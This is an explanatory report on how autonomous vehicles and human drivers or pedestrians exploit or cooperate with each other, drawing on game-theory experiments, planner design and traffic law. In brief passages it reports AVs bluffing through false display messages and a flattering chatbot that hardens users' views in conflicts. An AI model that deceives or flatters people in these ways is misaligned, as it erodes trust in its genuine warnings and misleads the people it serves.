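| | Crashes (no messages) | Crashes (with messages) | Took turns (no messages) | Took turns (with messages) |
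|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars | 18.7% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 17.3% |
| Physical cars | 11.3% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 24.7% |

Drivers of physical cars crashed less but took turns more often only when they could send messages. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any version.

Players' comments afterwards show the same contrast. One driver with automatic steering wrote, "[I] wasn't really concerned about the other driver." A driver without it, who had tried to alternate, explained, "I am courteous in real life."

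The follow-up isn't an independent replication of the 2023 result. Its figures for physical cars are almost the same as the earlier ones, and it cites a 2022 preregistration, so the physical half probably reuses much of the earlier data. The virtual half adds evidence from a different setting that automatic steering suppresses turn-taking.

Real traffic combines physical cars with signals, such as a wave or a flash of the headlights, and that combination produced the most turn-taking without assistance. Real traffic is also dangerous, and Shirado and colleagues note that people driving actual cars might be more cautious. Many drivers would hesitate to aim a real car at another one, even with excellent emergency steering.

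#### If only one car has automatic steering

In these experiments, both cars always had the same system. A mixed population would include encounters in which only one car has it. With the standard numbers, the driver with automatic steering still does best by going straight, because they get 7 or 10 instead of 6. A driver without it who knows this should go straight too. The assisted car then swerves, so its driver gets 7 and the other driver gets 10.

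Automated cars could leave their owners always giving way, much like crossings where pedestrians step out because a car is certain to stop. Nobody has tested whether this happens with automated cars.

### Why programming a car can make people more cooperative

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (De Melo and colleagues, 2019) reports a set of experiments in which people who programmed an autonomous vehicle to act for them cooperated more than people who made the choices themselves.

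Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes a dilemma about energy rather than space, in which participants chose whether to turn off the air conditioning. Doing so made the driver less comfortable but was better for the environment. Participants were significantly more likely to turn it off when they programmed the car than when they drove it.

The five experiments involved 1,225 people. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect of programming on cooperation did not depend on how selfish or generous participants generally were. The effect also persisted when participants could reprogram the car during the interaction, and it appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. The U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* reports that the researchers had expected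 machines to make people more selfish.

De Melo and colleagues' explanation is that a small immediate reward tempts people less when they decide in advance. A driver on a hot day wants cool air now, while someone writing a rule for the car thinks more about the overall result.

Other studies of delegation had similar results. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) found that people made fairer decisions in bargaining tasks when an agent represented them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found more cooperation when people let an agent play for them, but notes that results in this field depend on context. In *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, people cooperated more when they programmed autonomous vehicles in advance.

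These findings are compatible with those on automatic steering, because the machines did different jobs. De Melo and colleagues' participants still decided whether to cooperate, but they did so earlier, and programming the car did not change the payoff of each choice. Automatic steering removed the worst consequence of refusing to yield and controlled the final swerve. Automatic braking left the decision to swerve to the driver, and drivers who had it became more willing to give way.

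The tasks also differed. A driver can turn off the air conditioning without watching anyone else, but taking turns requires two people to notice and respond to each other's moves. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting people program in advance how often their car gives way in the chicken game, with and without automatic steering.

De Melo and colleagues' result is somewhat encouraging for cars whose owners choose the settings at home. It applies less to robotaxis, because a company chooses their driving style and has its own reasons to want quick trips. The programmers also changed their cars' instructions in response to how others behaved, so owners who kept meeting selfish cars might make their own more selfish.

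Even if people become more generous when they delegate to an AI, the people they interact with may become less generous. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when an AI made decisions for their partner.

### How imitation could spread cooperation

Evolutionary game theory can model how a whole society adapts to machines, which experiments with pairs can't show. In these models, people play games with one another, compare their earnings, and sometimes copy someone else's strategy.

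Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, model a population of people and AI agents playing single-round prisoner's dilemmas. A person with earnings *f* who compares themselves with someone earning *g* copies that player's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*g* − *f*))).

The number β measures how strongly earnings influence imitation. If the other player earns 1 more, the chance of copying them is 52% with β = 0.1, 73% with β = 1, and almost 100% with β = 10. When β is 0, people copy others half the time, regardless of earnings.

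Booker and colleagues compare two kinds of helpful AI. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate. "Discriminatory" agents cooperate only with people who cooperate, and the main version of the model assumes that these agents recognise cooperative people perfectly.

Suppose that a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4. Samaritans help cooperators and defectors alike, so a defector still earns slightly over 1 point more than a cooperator, however many Samaritans there are. But people can also copy the Samaritans. When earnings have little influence on whom people copy, the Samaritans serve as a large group of role models whose behavior never changes.

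Discriminatory agents are not role models in this version of the model. They work by withholding help from defectors. Let *N* be the number of people and *M* the number of AI agents. A cooperator then earns more than a defector when

(*M* − 1)/(*N* + *M* − 1) > cost/benefit.

With 100 people and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1 to 4, it takes at least 35 discriminatory agents to make cooperation pay.

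The following figures come from putting these invented numbers into Booker and colleagues' formulas. They assume that people very rarely change strategy at random, so that nearly everyone ends up doing the same thing. Each figure is the share of time that people spend all cooperating rather than all defecting:

| Influence of earnings (β) | No AI | 10 Samaritan | 10 discriminatory | 50 Samaritan | 50 discriminatory |
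|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | 100% | 34% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Always-cooperating agents do better when people pay little attention to who earns more, while discriminatory agents do better when people follow earnings closely, but only if there are enough of these agents to make cooperation profitable. Booker and colleagues reach the same general conclusion and call the two cases slow-moving and fast-moving societies.

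The Samaritan result depends heavily on people being willing to copy a machine. A driver who sees an AV let someone in might follow its example, or might think that this is just what such cars do, in which case Samaritans would lose their only advantage. The experiment by Wang and colleagues also gives some reason for doubt, since people cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than with agents that also looked after their own interests. But it measured how people treated the agents, while the model is about how people come to behave in general.

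The formulas may also understate the effect of Samaritans. They assume that when all the people in a society defect, they keep defecting until one of them changes strategy at random, although in the model a defector could also copy a Samaritan.

### Generous givers and strict receivers

Many encounters are less symmetrical than the prisoner's dilemma, because one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse it. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models such encounters with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a receiver. They divide it as proposed if the receiver accepts, but neither gets anything if the receiver refuses.

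Proposers in the model offer either half of the money or a tenth. Some receivers accept any offer, while others refuse less than half. There are 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who copy successful players in their own role. The researchers add three kinds of AI agent:

- Generous proposers always offer half.
- Strict receivers refuse anything less than half.
- Discriminatory proposers offer half to receivers who would refuse less, and a tenth to everyone else.

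Strict receivers promoted fairness better than generous proposers. When earnings had little influence on imitation (β = 0.1), a single strict receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. When earnings had a strong influence (β = 100), it took about 58 strict receivers or only about 8 discriminatory proposers, and generous proposers had no effect.

Generous proposers fail because they give receivers no reason to become stricter. A receiver who accepts anything gets half from a generous AI, as a strict receiver does, but also gets something from a stingy human, whose offer a strict receiver would reject. Strict receivers, by contrast, make stingy offers less profitable, and discriminatory proposers penalize receivers who accept such offers.

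The exact numbers for β = 100 look too low. Suppose all human receivers accept any offer and there are 58 strict AI receivers. A stingy proposer keeps 0.9 of the money with 100 of the 158 receivers, which averages 0.57, while a fair proposer gets 0.5, so people who almost always follow higher earnings would remain stingy. Fair offers earn more only when there are more than 80 strict receivers. By the same calculation, discriminatory proposers need more than 25 agents instead of 8. That is still fewer, so the ranking does not change.

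Discriminatory proposers are also more sensitive to the size of the offers. Across the payoffs and imitation strengths that Song and colleagues tested, they led to almost complete fairness in about 50% of cases, compared with about 88% for combinations of generous proposers and strict receivers.

Applying this model directly to driving would be risky. A strict receiver is like a car that does not yield to pushy drivers, and a generous proposer is like a car that always gives way. But refusing an offer in the ultimatum game costs only money, while refusing to give way on the road can cause a crash. Whether a car can reward courtesy safely depends on its design. The model also assumes that its discriminatory agents know exactly what each person would accept, and that everyone can meet everyone else.

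### What could happen to courtesy on real roads

None of these models uses data on how drivers copy one another. Researchers would have to find out whether drivers notice who gets ahead, whether they treat AVs as examples to follow, and how quickly they change their habits. *Traffic Games* comes closer to real driving by simulating a freeway on which each driver has some probability of cooperating when another wants to change lanes. It counts lost speed as a harm and gained speed as a benefit. A similar simulation could include AVs that never let anyone in.

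The Brisbane car-park experiment allows a rough estimate of one effect. Suppose that the rates for slow traffic stay fixed, at 56% without a favour and 81% after one, and that drivers respond only to whether the last vehicle they needed to stop for them did so. If *q* is the chance that it did, the share of human drivers who give way is 0.56 + 0.25*q*. Once behaviour settles down, the shares are these:

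| AVs as a share of vehicles | Human drivers who give way if AVs never do | Human drivers who give way if AVs always do |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 64% | 78% |

On these assumptions, AVs that never give way make people less courteous, but courtesy does not collapse, because most drivers (56%) give way without needing a favour first. It would collapse only if that share fell too. This could happen if people gave way mainly because they believed that others generally do, and came to think that the custom was over. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

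*Sycophantic AI* (Cheng et al., 2026) shows that an AI system can also weaken cooperation between people without taking part in their dispute. People discussed real conflicts with a chatbot, and a flattering chatbot made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. However, this isn't evidence about driving.

To find out whether courtesy is declining on the road, researchers would need to count how often human drivers give way to other human drivers, before and after AVs become common in a city. They would also need cities without AVs for comparison, since habits may change for other reasons. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% in how often drivers give way, with 80% probability, would take about 1,250 encounters in each period, even if every encounter were independent. A fall to 64% would take about 270. Robotaxi companies keep moving into new cities,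 so researchers can still record how people drive there before the cars arrive.

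## How can a vehicle be courteous without being exploited?

Engineers can make a vehicle courteous by penalizing its software for the delays it causes other people. This discourages the vehicle from exploiting them, but people can still exploit the vehicle, because a car that puts everyone else's convenience first will give way to anyone who pushes in. The vehicle therefore also needs a response to people who keep pushing in, and that response must not put anyone at risk of injury.

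### Charging a car for inconvenience

As planners got better at predicting people's reactions, the cars they controlled began to cut people off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, blamed the cars' objectives, which covered only their own safety and driving quality. They added a courtesy term, so that the car chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = own cost + *w* × max(0, *D* − *B*)

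*D* is the other driver's cost if the car carries out the plan and the driver responds as well as possible. *B* is the driver's cost under a baseline, such as a road without the car. The inconvenience is the amount by which *D* exceeds *B*, and the weight *w* sets how much it counts. The term is never negative, so the car isn't rewarded for leaving the driver better off than under the baseline.

Suppose a car wants to change lanes near another driver and has three plans, with these invented costs in seconds:

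| Plan | Own cost | Driver's extra cost | Total if *w* = 0.2 | Total if *w* = 1 | Total if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 3 | **1.6** | 4 | 10 |
| Move in ahead with a larger gap | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | **3** | 5 |
| Merge behind | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

When *w* is 1, the car counts a second of the driver's time as much as a second of its own and picks the plan with the smallest combined delay. The car cuts in close if *w* is below 0.5, leaves a larger gap if it is between 0.5 and 2, and merges behind if it is above 2.

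Sun and colleagues saw both changes in simulation. At a speed equivalent to about 31 km/h on a full-sized road, a selfish car moved in so close that the human driver had to brake. As the researchers raised the weight on courtesy, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could keep a steady speed. At about 32 km/h, the selfish car still cut in, but a courteous one slowed down and merged behind. When turning left, the selfish car forced an oncoming driver to brake, while the courteous car waited for the driver.

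The courtesy term needs a good response model, because *D* is only a prediction. The simulated car was given the driver's exact costs. A real car that underestimated how much people dislike braking would cut in on them while calculating that it caused hardly any inconvenience.

### Inconvenience compared with what?

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines for the driver's cost:

- **Car absent:** the driver has the road without the car.
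- **Car fully helpful:** the car does whatever suits the driver best, even blocking other traffic for them.
- **Car carrying on as before:** the car keeps doing what it was already doing, and the driver adjusts.

In the lane change and the left turn, the choice makes no difference, because the driver would continue undisturbed under all three. It matters when a driver wants to turn right into the path of a car coming from the left. Suppose the turn costs the driver 2 seconds if they go first and 5 if they wait, while the car loses 2 seconds by yielding and nothing by going first. With *w* = 1, these are the car's total costs:

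| Baseline | Driver's baseline cost | Total if the car goes first | Total if the car yields | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 2 | 3 | 2 | Driver |
| Car fully helpful | 2 | 3 | 2 | Driver |
| Car carrying on as before | 5 | 0 | 2 | Car |

The simulated car behaved the same way. It slowed down for the driver under the first two baselines and went first under the third.

The baseline matters only because the courtesy term can't fall below zero. Without that floor, *w* × *B* would be subtracted from the cost of every plan equally, and the car would make the same choice whatever the baseline. In this example it would always yield. Sun and colleagues justify the floor with a finding from psychology that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. They conclude that a car should focus on not making drivers worse off.

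None of the three baselines accounts for who has priority. The first two count every delay as the car's fault, even when the car has priority, which leaves it open to exploitation. The third favours the car because the planner recalculates at every step, so once the car has sped up, its new motion can count as "carrying on as before" and incur no further penalty.

A fairer baseline would be the one used earlier to judge exploitation: the right of way or, where no rule applies, taking turns. The car would then have to give the driver a turn, but would not have to yield every time. The formula allows such a baseline, although Sun and colleagues did not test one.

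### How much should courtesy weigh?

People seem to give some weight to the inconvenience they cause. Sun and colleagues studied 153 lane changes recorded by cameras on Interstate 80 in California. From 100 of them, they inferred two models of what drivers were trying to achieve, one with a courtesy term and one without, and then used each model to plan the other 53. The plans from the model with courtesy were much closer to what the drivers had done, and left more room for the driver behind. Some of that room may have been for the merging driver's own safety, though, which the model's simple safety measure may not have captured fully.

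A weight inferred from human driving describes how people drive, which may not be how an AV should drive. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers could set it higher, especially when a car has no passengers, but admit that the right weight is hard to find.

Too much courtesy can slow traffic overall. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulates AVs choosing routes through the street networks of Ingolstadt and Provins. When AVs minimised only their own travel times, human drivers' trips became longer, whatever share of the traffic was automated. When AVs also took into account the delays they caused, their own trips became longer, and giving those delays more than a certain weight increased travel time across the whole system.

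Safety needs a similar balance. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares cars that minimise the risk to themselves, the risk to others or the combined risk. Cars that considered only one side put the other at significantly more risk. Minimising the combined risk protected each side nearly as well as minimising that side's risk alone.

A car can also be courteous to one person in a way that inconveniences another. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, a car had to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. With a high enough weight on courtesy, the car first backed up to block the car behind it, so that an oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. The researchers doubt this would be practical on a real road.

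### Why courtesy alone invites exploitation

If the courtesy term has a high weight and a generous baseline, the car gives way every time, and anyone who knows this does better by going first. The term doesn't take past encounters into account, so the car stays just as courteous however often people push in.

Drivers could also learn to influence the calculation, and a courtesy term can favour pushy drivers over accommodating ones. Sun and colleagues' courteous car merged ahead of the driver at the lower speed but behind at the slightly higher one, where braking would have inconvenienced the driver more. A driver who wanted to keep such a car out might only need to speed up a little. One who eased off would be less inconvenienced by braking, so the car would be more likely to move in ahead.

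One reply is that a little exploitation is tolerable. If a pedestrian saves 10 seconds by stepping out and delays one passenger by 4, together they save 6 seconds. Many people also respond to steady courtesy with courtesy of their own, as some of the laboratory games showed. But on a busy street, a few people can stop a car repeatedly. If 20 pedestrians a minute reach the kerb and one in ten steps out, the car has to stop every 30 seconds on average.

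Another reply is to make pushing in less rewarding, which designers can attempt in several ways.

### Deterrents that don't hurt anyone

Camara and Fox model a crossing as a series of small chicken games. A pedestrian and a car approach the same point, and at each step both choose to move fast or slow. The researchers work backwards from the last step, where someone has passed or the two have collided, to find the best choice at each earlier step. The best strategy for both sides is partly random. Each becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that neither will, which gives the pedestrian a reason to consider waiting.

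In this form, the deterrent works only if the car occasionally hits someone. No designer should use it, or any other deterrent that depends on a real risk of injury, however small, because that would mean choosing in advance to injure some people to save others time. Camara and Fox also call deliberate collisions unethical, and look for milder but more frequent penalties. They mention horns, public displays and jets of water, but concentrate on personal space, which extends from about 0.45 to 1.2 metres around a person. A car could make someone blocking its way uncomfortable by edging into this space without touching them.

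Whether a car can do this safely depends on its speed. Camara and Fox give the stopping distance as

*vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*),

where *v* is the car's speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyres and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and friction of 0.7, a car needs about 0.3 metres to stop from 4 km/h, 1.1 metres from 10 km/h and 6.7 metres from 30 km/h. At walking pace, it can enter someone's personal space and still stop well short of them. At 10 km/h it has almost no margin, and at 30 km/h it can't enter that space without endangering the person.

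Even a slow approach can frighten someone into stepping back in front of another vehicle, and a blind person or a small child may not notice it. A car that edged towards people who had priority would also be exploiting them. So the method is suitable, at most, for a nearly stationary car that has priority and faces an adult who has clearly seen it.

#### What people did in front of such cars

Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle*, used virtual reality to test a car that ran the sequential model. It could slow down for a pedestrian but never stopped completely. Participants didn't know that the car was automated.

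| Experiment | People | Car's lowest speed | Encounters in which the pedestrian crossed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: street | 11 | 15 km/h | 6 of 55 (11%) |
| 2: street | 9 | 15 km/h | 12 of 130 (9%) |
| 3: park path | 6 | 4 km/h | 30 of 88 (34%) |

Camara and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, which is plausible, but the third experiment also had a smaller car and a narrower path. The experiments show that people hesitate to cross in front of a car that might not stop. They provide little evidence about harmless deterrents, because the virtual car could hit people. The researchers proposed using personal space as a deterrent instead, but did not test it.

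Soni and Fox later used a real vehicle. For safety, it moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and its one passenger held a switch that would cut the power if released. The 27 pedestrians had to take tiny steps, and each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle in 43%.

The model fitted best if pedestrians treated a collision as no worse than losing 3 seconds. People who feared injury would have considered a collision far worse, so Soni and Fox suggest that participants were partly avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle close to them. Participants may also have felt safe. The passenger had to make three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger. The study didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yielded, so it can't show that the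 vehicle's behaviour discouraged anyone from pushing in.

#### Bluffing

A car could also pretend that it won't stop. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) asked whether an AV's external display, which tells other drivers what the AV intends to do, should ever show a false message for everyone's benefit. For example, the AV could announce that it will go first and then yield. In their model of a human driver turning left across an AV's path, a successful deception improved safety in 40 of 484 cases.

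A bluff needn't endanger anyone if the car is ready to brake, but it works only while people believe it. In a driving simulator, the display made encounters less efficient when participants had little trust in it. If a fleet bluffed regularly, people would have a reason to ignore its true messages, including warnings.

Other deterrents may also wear off. In experiments reported in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), cars that used game theory to influence drivers succeeded at first. Over repeated encounters, online participants learned to ignore the cars' moves, and drivers in a simulator learned to anticipate and avoid them. Pedestrians may similarly learn that a car edging towards them always stops.

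### Adapting to the other driver

A car can respond to what the other driver does instead of following a fixed policy. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang and colleagues had 50 New York drivers meet three kinds of AV at virtual junctions without traffic lights. One always tried to yield, one never did, and one used a model trained on encounters between human drivers. If the model rated crossing as inappropriate, the adaptive car kept slowing down and rechecking until conditions improved.

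Drivers found the adaptive car the least stressful and the never-yielding car the most stressful. The yielding car made them hesitate the most, because it slowed to a crawl without stopping and they couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One driver called it "pushy aggressive". A car that yields should therefore do so clearly. This saves considerate people time, although it also lets exploiters be certain that the car will give way.

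The study measured how drivers felt, but not whether they exploited the cars. The cars all looked the same and appeared in random order, so drivers couldn't learn which ones they could exploit. The adaptive car might be harder to exploit than one that always yields, because drivers can't be sure it will give way. But it had no memory of earlier encounters, and if the people in its training data usually gave way to pushy drivers, it may have learned to do the same.

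#### Learning the norms behind human behaviour

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tried to find out what makes human encounters go well. In a simple computer game, 96 people played a pedestrian or a driver approaching the same crossing. They lost points for changing speed, earned a bonus for passing first and paid a large penalty for colliding. The researchers compared good and bad outcomes in 3,456 encounters and identified three principles:

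- **Predictable outcome:** it becomes clear early on who will go first.
- **Complementary roles:** one side claims priority and the other gives way.
- **Awareness of advantage:** the side with the better position or speed usually goes first.

They included these principles in the instructions to a language model and trained a smaller, faster model to copy its decisions. When this smaller model played with people, the two players' combined score was 43% higher than when people played each other. The people it played with also scored higher on average than those who played with any other version of the AI, so its gains didn't come at their expense.

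However, the principles don't guarantee that the two sides take turns fairly. If the car always goes first and the pedestrian always waits, their roles are complementary and the outcome is predictable. The third principle could also favour exploitation. Pedestrians lost more points in a collision than drivers did, and the car tended to pass first even when neither side had a better position or speed. An AI that learns to respect this advantage may learn that the person with more to lose should give way.

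The researchers varied and concealed the pairings so that players couldn't return favours or hold grudges. This helped them study single encounters, but the experiment can't show whether the AI would share priority fairly over time or how people would treat it once they knew its habits. Developers could add a fourth principle, that over many similar encounters each side should go first about equally often.

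### Reasoning about people's intentions

A pedestrian may step out because she hasn't seen the car, because she urgently needs to cross, or because she knows the car will stop. Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, argue that autonomous vehicles should take account of bad intentions. In their extreme examples, a car should protect its passengers from a carjacker and protect people outside if someone tries to use it as a weapon.

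For ordinary crossings, they propose two types of AV that pedestrians can't tell apart, one that prioritizes people outside the car and one that prioritizes its passengers. A pedestrian then makes the same calculation as in the earlier crossing game, with *p* as the share of cars that prioritize people outside. If being hit has a payoff of −1,000, she steps out only if *p* is above 99.8%, so about 1 passenger-first car in 500 is enough to make her wait. But the proposal fails the safety limit because passenger-first cars would risk a collision rather than yield.

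The same calculation applies to a harmless version, in which every car stops in time but the assertive ones edge forward until the pedestrian steps back. She loses a few seconds and feels some discomfort, which together count as 4 units instead of 1,000. The threshold falls to 60%, so more than 40% of cars would have to be assertive to deter her. A mild penalty deters people only if they meet it often, and many of those who met it would have done nothing wrong.

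The model also leaves out how a car would recognise an intention, since neither type learns anything about the pedestrian. A real car should brake for her whatever her reason for stepping out. Its judgement of her intentions could safely affect only what it does after braking, such as whether it sets off promptly once she has crossed or waits for other people at the kerb.

### Messages between vehicles

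Vehicles could use radio messages to settle who goes first before either has to brake. Wang, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles*, surveyed 407 drivers in Changsha, China, about junctions without traffic lights. In the survey, such messages reduced drivers' stated intention to bully automated vehicles, especially among women, older drivers and very experienced drivers.

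This evidence concerns what drivers intend to do rather than how they actually drive. Perhaps drivers would push in less if they knew what the AV was going to do, or if they felt less anonymous. A road test could separate these explanations by comparing messages that give only the AV's plan with messages that also identify both vehicles.

Messages can't help with pedestrians or older cars that lack the equipment, and they create a new way to cheat. Liu, Sun and Tian describe a simulation in which selfish vehicles sent false information to a junction's controller to go first. This usually reduced how much traffic the junction could handle. An AV could exploit people in the same way, for instance by claiming to be in a hurry on every trip. Any system that grants priority based on messages would need to check them against what the vehicles do.

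### Returning courtesy and withdrawing it

The most direct evidence that a car can discourage exploitation comes from an online game in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019). People crossed a one-lane bridge 20 times against a virtual self-driving car, and the vehicle that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took, so they could earn more by driving onto the bridge out of turn and forcing the car to back off.

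One version of the car always backed off. The other also backed off, but in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked the player for about 18 seconds, sounding its horn. If the player then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating.

| | Cautious car | Reciprocal car |
|---|---|---|
| Players who took advantage at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Stopped after the first time | 0 | 14 |
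| Did it again | 16 | 17 |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0016), and most of the other players who faced the reciprocal car stopped after a few more rounds. One player explained that the cautious car was "completely submissive". Cooper and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay, but players' comments suggest that the delay mattered more.

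The researchers chose the delay by calculating the car's best strategy among those that held the player's earnings to 2 cents. Without that limit, the car's best strategy was to cross first every time, whoever had the right of way. The same calculation can therefore produce a car that discourages bullies or one that bullies people, depending on when it is applied. Cooper and colleagues' car did not bully people because it respected the right of way unless the player had just violated it.

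#### A fleet with a shared memory

In the bridge game, people met the same car 20 times. On the road, a driver may never meet the same AV again, but if all the cars in a fleet share a memory, the driver is in effect dealing with one partner.

Suppose a driver normally takes turns with a fleet's cars and gets an average of 8 per encounter. Taking advantage of one of them brings 10, a gain of 2. If the fleet then withdraws its courtesy, the driver gets 6 in each later encounter and so loses 2 every time. With *n* later encounters, the overall result is

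2 − 2*n*.

A driver therefore gains from taking advantage only if they expect fewer than one later encounter with the fleet. A tourist on the way to the airport might gain, but a commuter who meets the fleet every day would lose.

The fleet can deter a driver from taking advantage of its courtesy by withdrawing it briefly. Withdrawing it for one encounter cancels the driver's gain, and doing so for two leaves the driver worse off than if they had shown restraint. But the fleet must recognise the driver. If it does so in only one later encounter out of ten, the driver has to expect more than ten encounters before restraint becomes the better choice.

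Withdrawing courtesy also has a limit that the payoffs don't show. The fleet can decline to open a gap, but if the driver forces a way in, the car still has to brake, and the driver gets 10 again. The penalty works only when the driver needs a favour, such as a gap at the end of a ramp. Reciprocity is less suited to pedestrians than to drivers, because a pedestrian who steps out only needs the car to stop, and every car in the fleet will. The bridge was also an unusually convenient place for retaliation, because the car could block the player safely and nobody was waiting behind it.

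#### Recognising people and making mistakes

A fleet could recognise drivers by their number plates, but it could recognise pedestrians only by their faces or other personal features. Camara and Fox warn that models of individual pedestrians would raise problems of consent under European data protection law. Predicting behaviour from someone's age, gender or clothing would avoid identifying them, but it would be a form of prejudice. Several people may drive the same car, so a number plate may not identify the driver, and a fleet that stores the plate of every car it meets also records where people go. Deleting each record after a few days would limit the harm to privacy, but also shorten the period in which the fleet could respond.

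The fleet would also misjudge some drivers. Suppose drivers take advantage of its cars in 50 out of 1,000 encounters. If the software detects 80% of these cases and wrongly flags drivers in 5% of the others, it will flag 40 exploiters and about 48 innocent drivers, so more than half of those who lose the fleet's courtesy will have done nothing wrong.

Waiting for a second offence would help a great deal. If the 50 exploiters behaved the same way again and the errors were independent, the fleet would flag 32 of them twice, but only two or three of the 950 other drivers. But errors are often not independent. Software that mistakes late braking for aggression will flag the same late brakers repeatedly. A driver may also push in for a good reason, such as rushing to a hospital. The penalty should therefore be small, end quickly and never go beyond withholding a favour the fleet didn't owe.

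#### Taking turns without knowing who anyone is

An AV can avoid most of these problems by letting one vehicle in and then taking its own turn. It needs to keep a record of only the last few seconds. If ten cars are waiting in a side road, letting them all in delays the AV and everyone behind it by about 12 seconds, using the earlier merging example's figure of 1.2 seconds per car. Letting in only one delays them by 1.2 seconds. The rule also restrains the AV when it is waiting to merge, because it has to leave the next turn to someone else. Drivers can still force their way in, but they can no longer count on the AV to offer one gap after another.

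A company that counts the gaps its cars accept and offer could also use the totals to set the courtesy weight. If the cars accepted 1,000 gaps in slow traffic in a week and offered only 700, the company could raise the weight until the numbers were closer. It would not need to know who the other drivers were. Robotaxis would have to offer more gaps than most cars, since they pull out from the kerb after every stop and so accept more.

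## Which laws, liability rules and street designs discourage exploitation on both sides?

A company may lose money by making its cars more courteous, and a person who pushes in front of a cautious car usually faces no penalty. Outside pressure can change both incentives. Traffic law restrains driverless cars that break rules, and fault-based liability gives people a reason to stay careful around them. Neither does much about someone who lawfully takes courtesy without returning it. Street design can go further, because a signal or road marking can assign the right of way instead of leaving it to courtesy.

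### When an operator pays for the delay it causes

A robotaxi company earns more if its cars finish their trips sooner, because each car can carry more passengers in a day. A car that saves time by pushing in delays the people behind it, few of whom are the company's customers.

In the earlier merging example, pushing in saved a car 5 seconds and cost ten drivers in the queue 12 seconds in total. If the company's own cars make up a share *s* of that queue, the company loses 12*s* seconds. Pushing in pays as long as 12*s* is less than 5, which means a share below about 42%:

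| Company's share of the queue | Time its other cars lose | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 s | Gains 4.9 s |
| 20% | 2.4 s | Gains 2.6 s |
| 42% | 5 s | About even |
| 60% | 7.2 s | Loses 2.2 s |

A very large fleet has a selfish reason to be considerate. Economists have made the same argument about airlines. *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* (Brueckner, 2002) showed that a carrier takes account of the delays its flights cause one another, but not the delays they cause its rivals.

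I expect this effect to be weak on the road, at least while robotaxis are a small part of traffic. Two companies with a quarter of the queue each would both push in, even though a single company with half of it would not. A fleet also knows where its own cars are, so it could choose to push in only where few of them are waiting behind.

A city could instead charge the company for the delay. At $30 an hour, the 12 seconds of delay are worth 10 cents and the 5 seconds saved are worth about 4, so charging for the full delay would make pushing in unprofitable. An ordinary charge per mile wouldn't work, because a car would pay the same whether or not it pushed in. The city would need the fleet's logs and an agreed way to estimate how long the queue would have taken without the merge.

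The company also doesn't pay for most of the delay a car causes by being too timid, so charging it for delay would discourage excessive timidity.

### How police cite a car with no driver

In 2025, police officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, explains in the Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the state's traffic tickets had to go to a licensed person, and the car had no licensed driver.

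Since July 1, 2026, California Vehicle Code section 38752 has let an officer who sees an AV break a traffic law issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate. If the San Bruno officers stopped the same car today, they could tell its remote operator that a notice was coming and leave the notice with the car's registration documents. If they saw the violation but didn't stop the car, they could send the notice to the company.

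The company must then pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). If the officer thought the car was putting people at risk and marked the notice for priority review, the company has 24 hours. The DMV reviews the incident and decides what the company has to fix.

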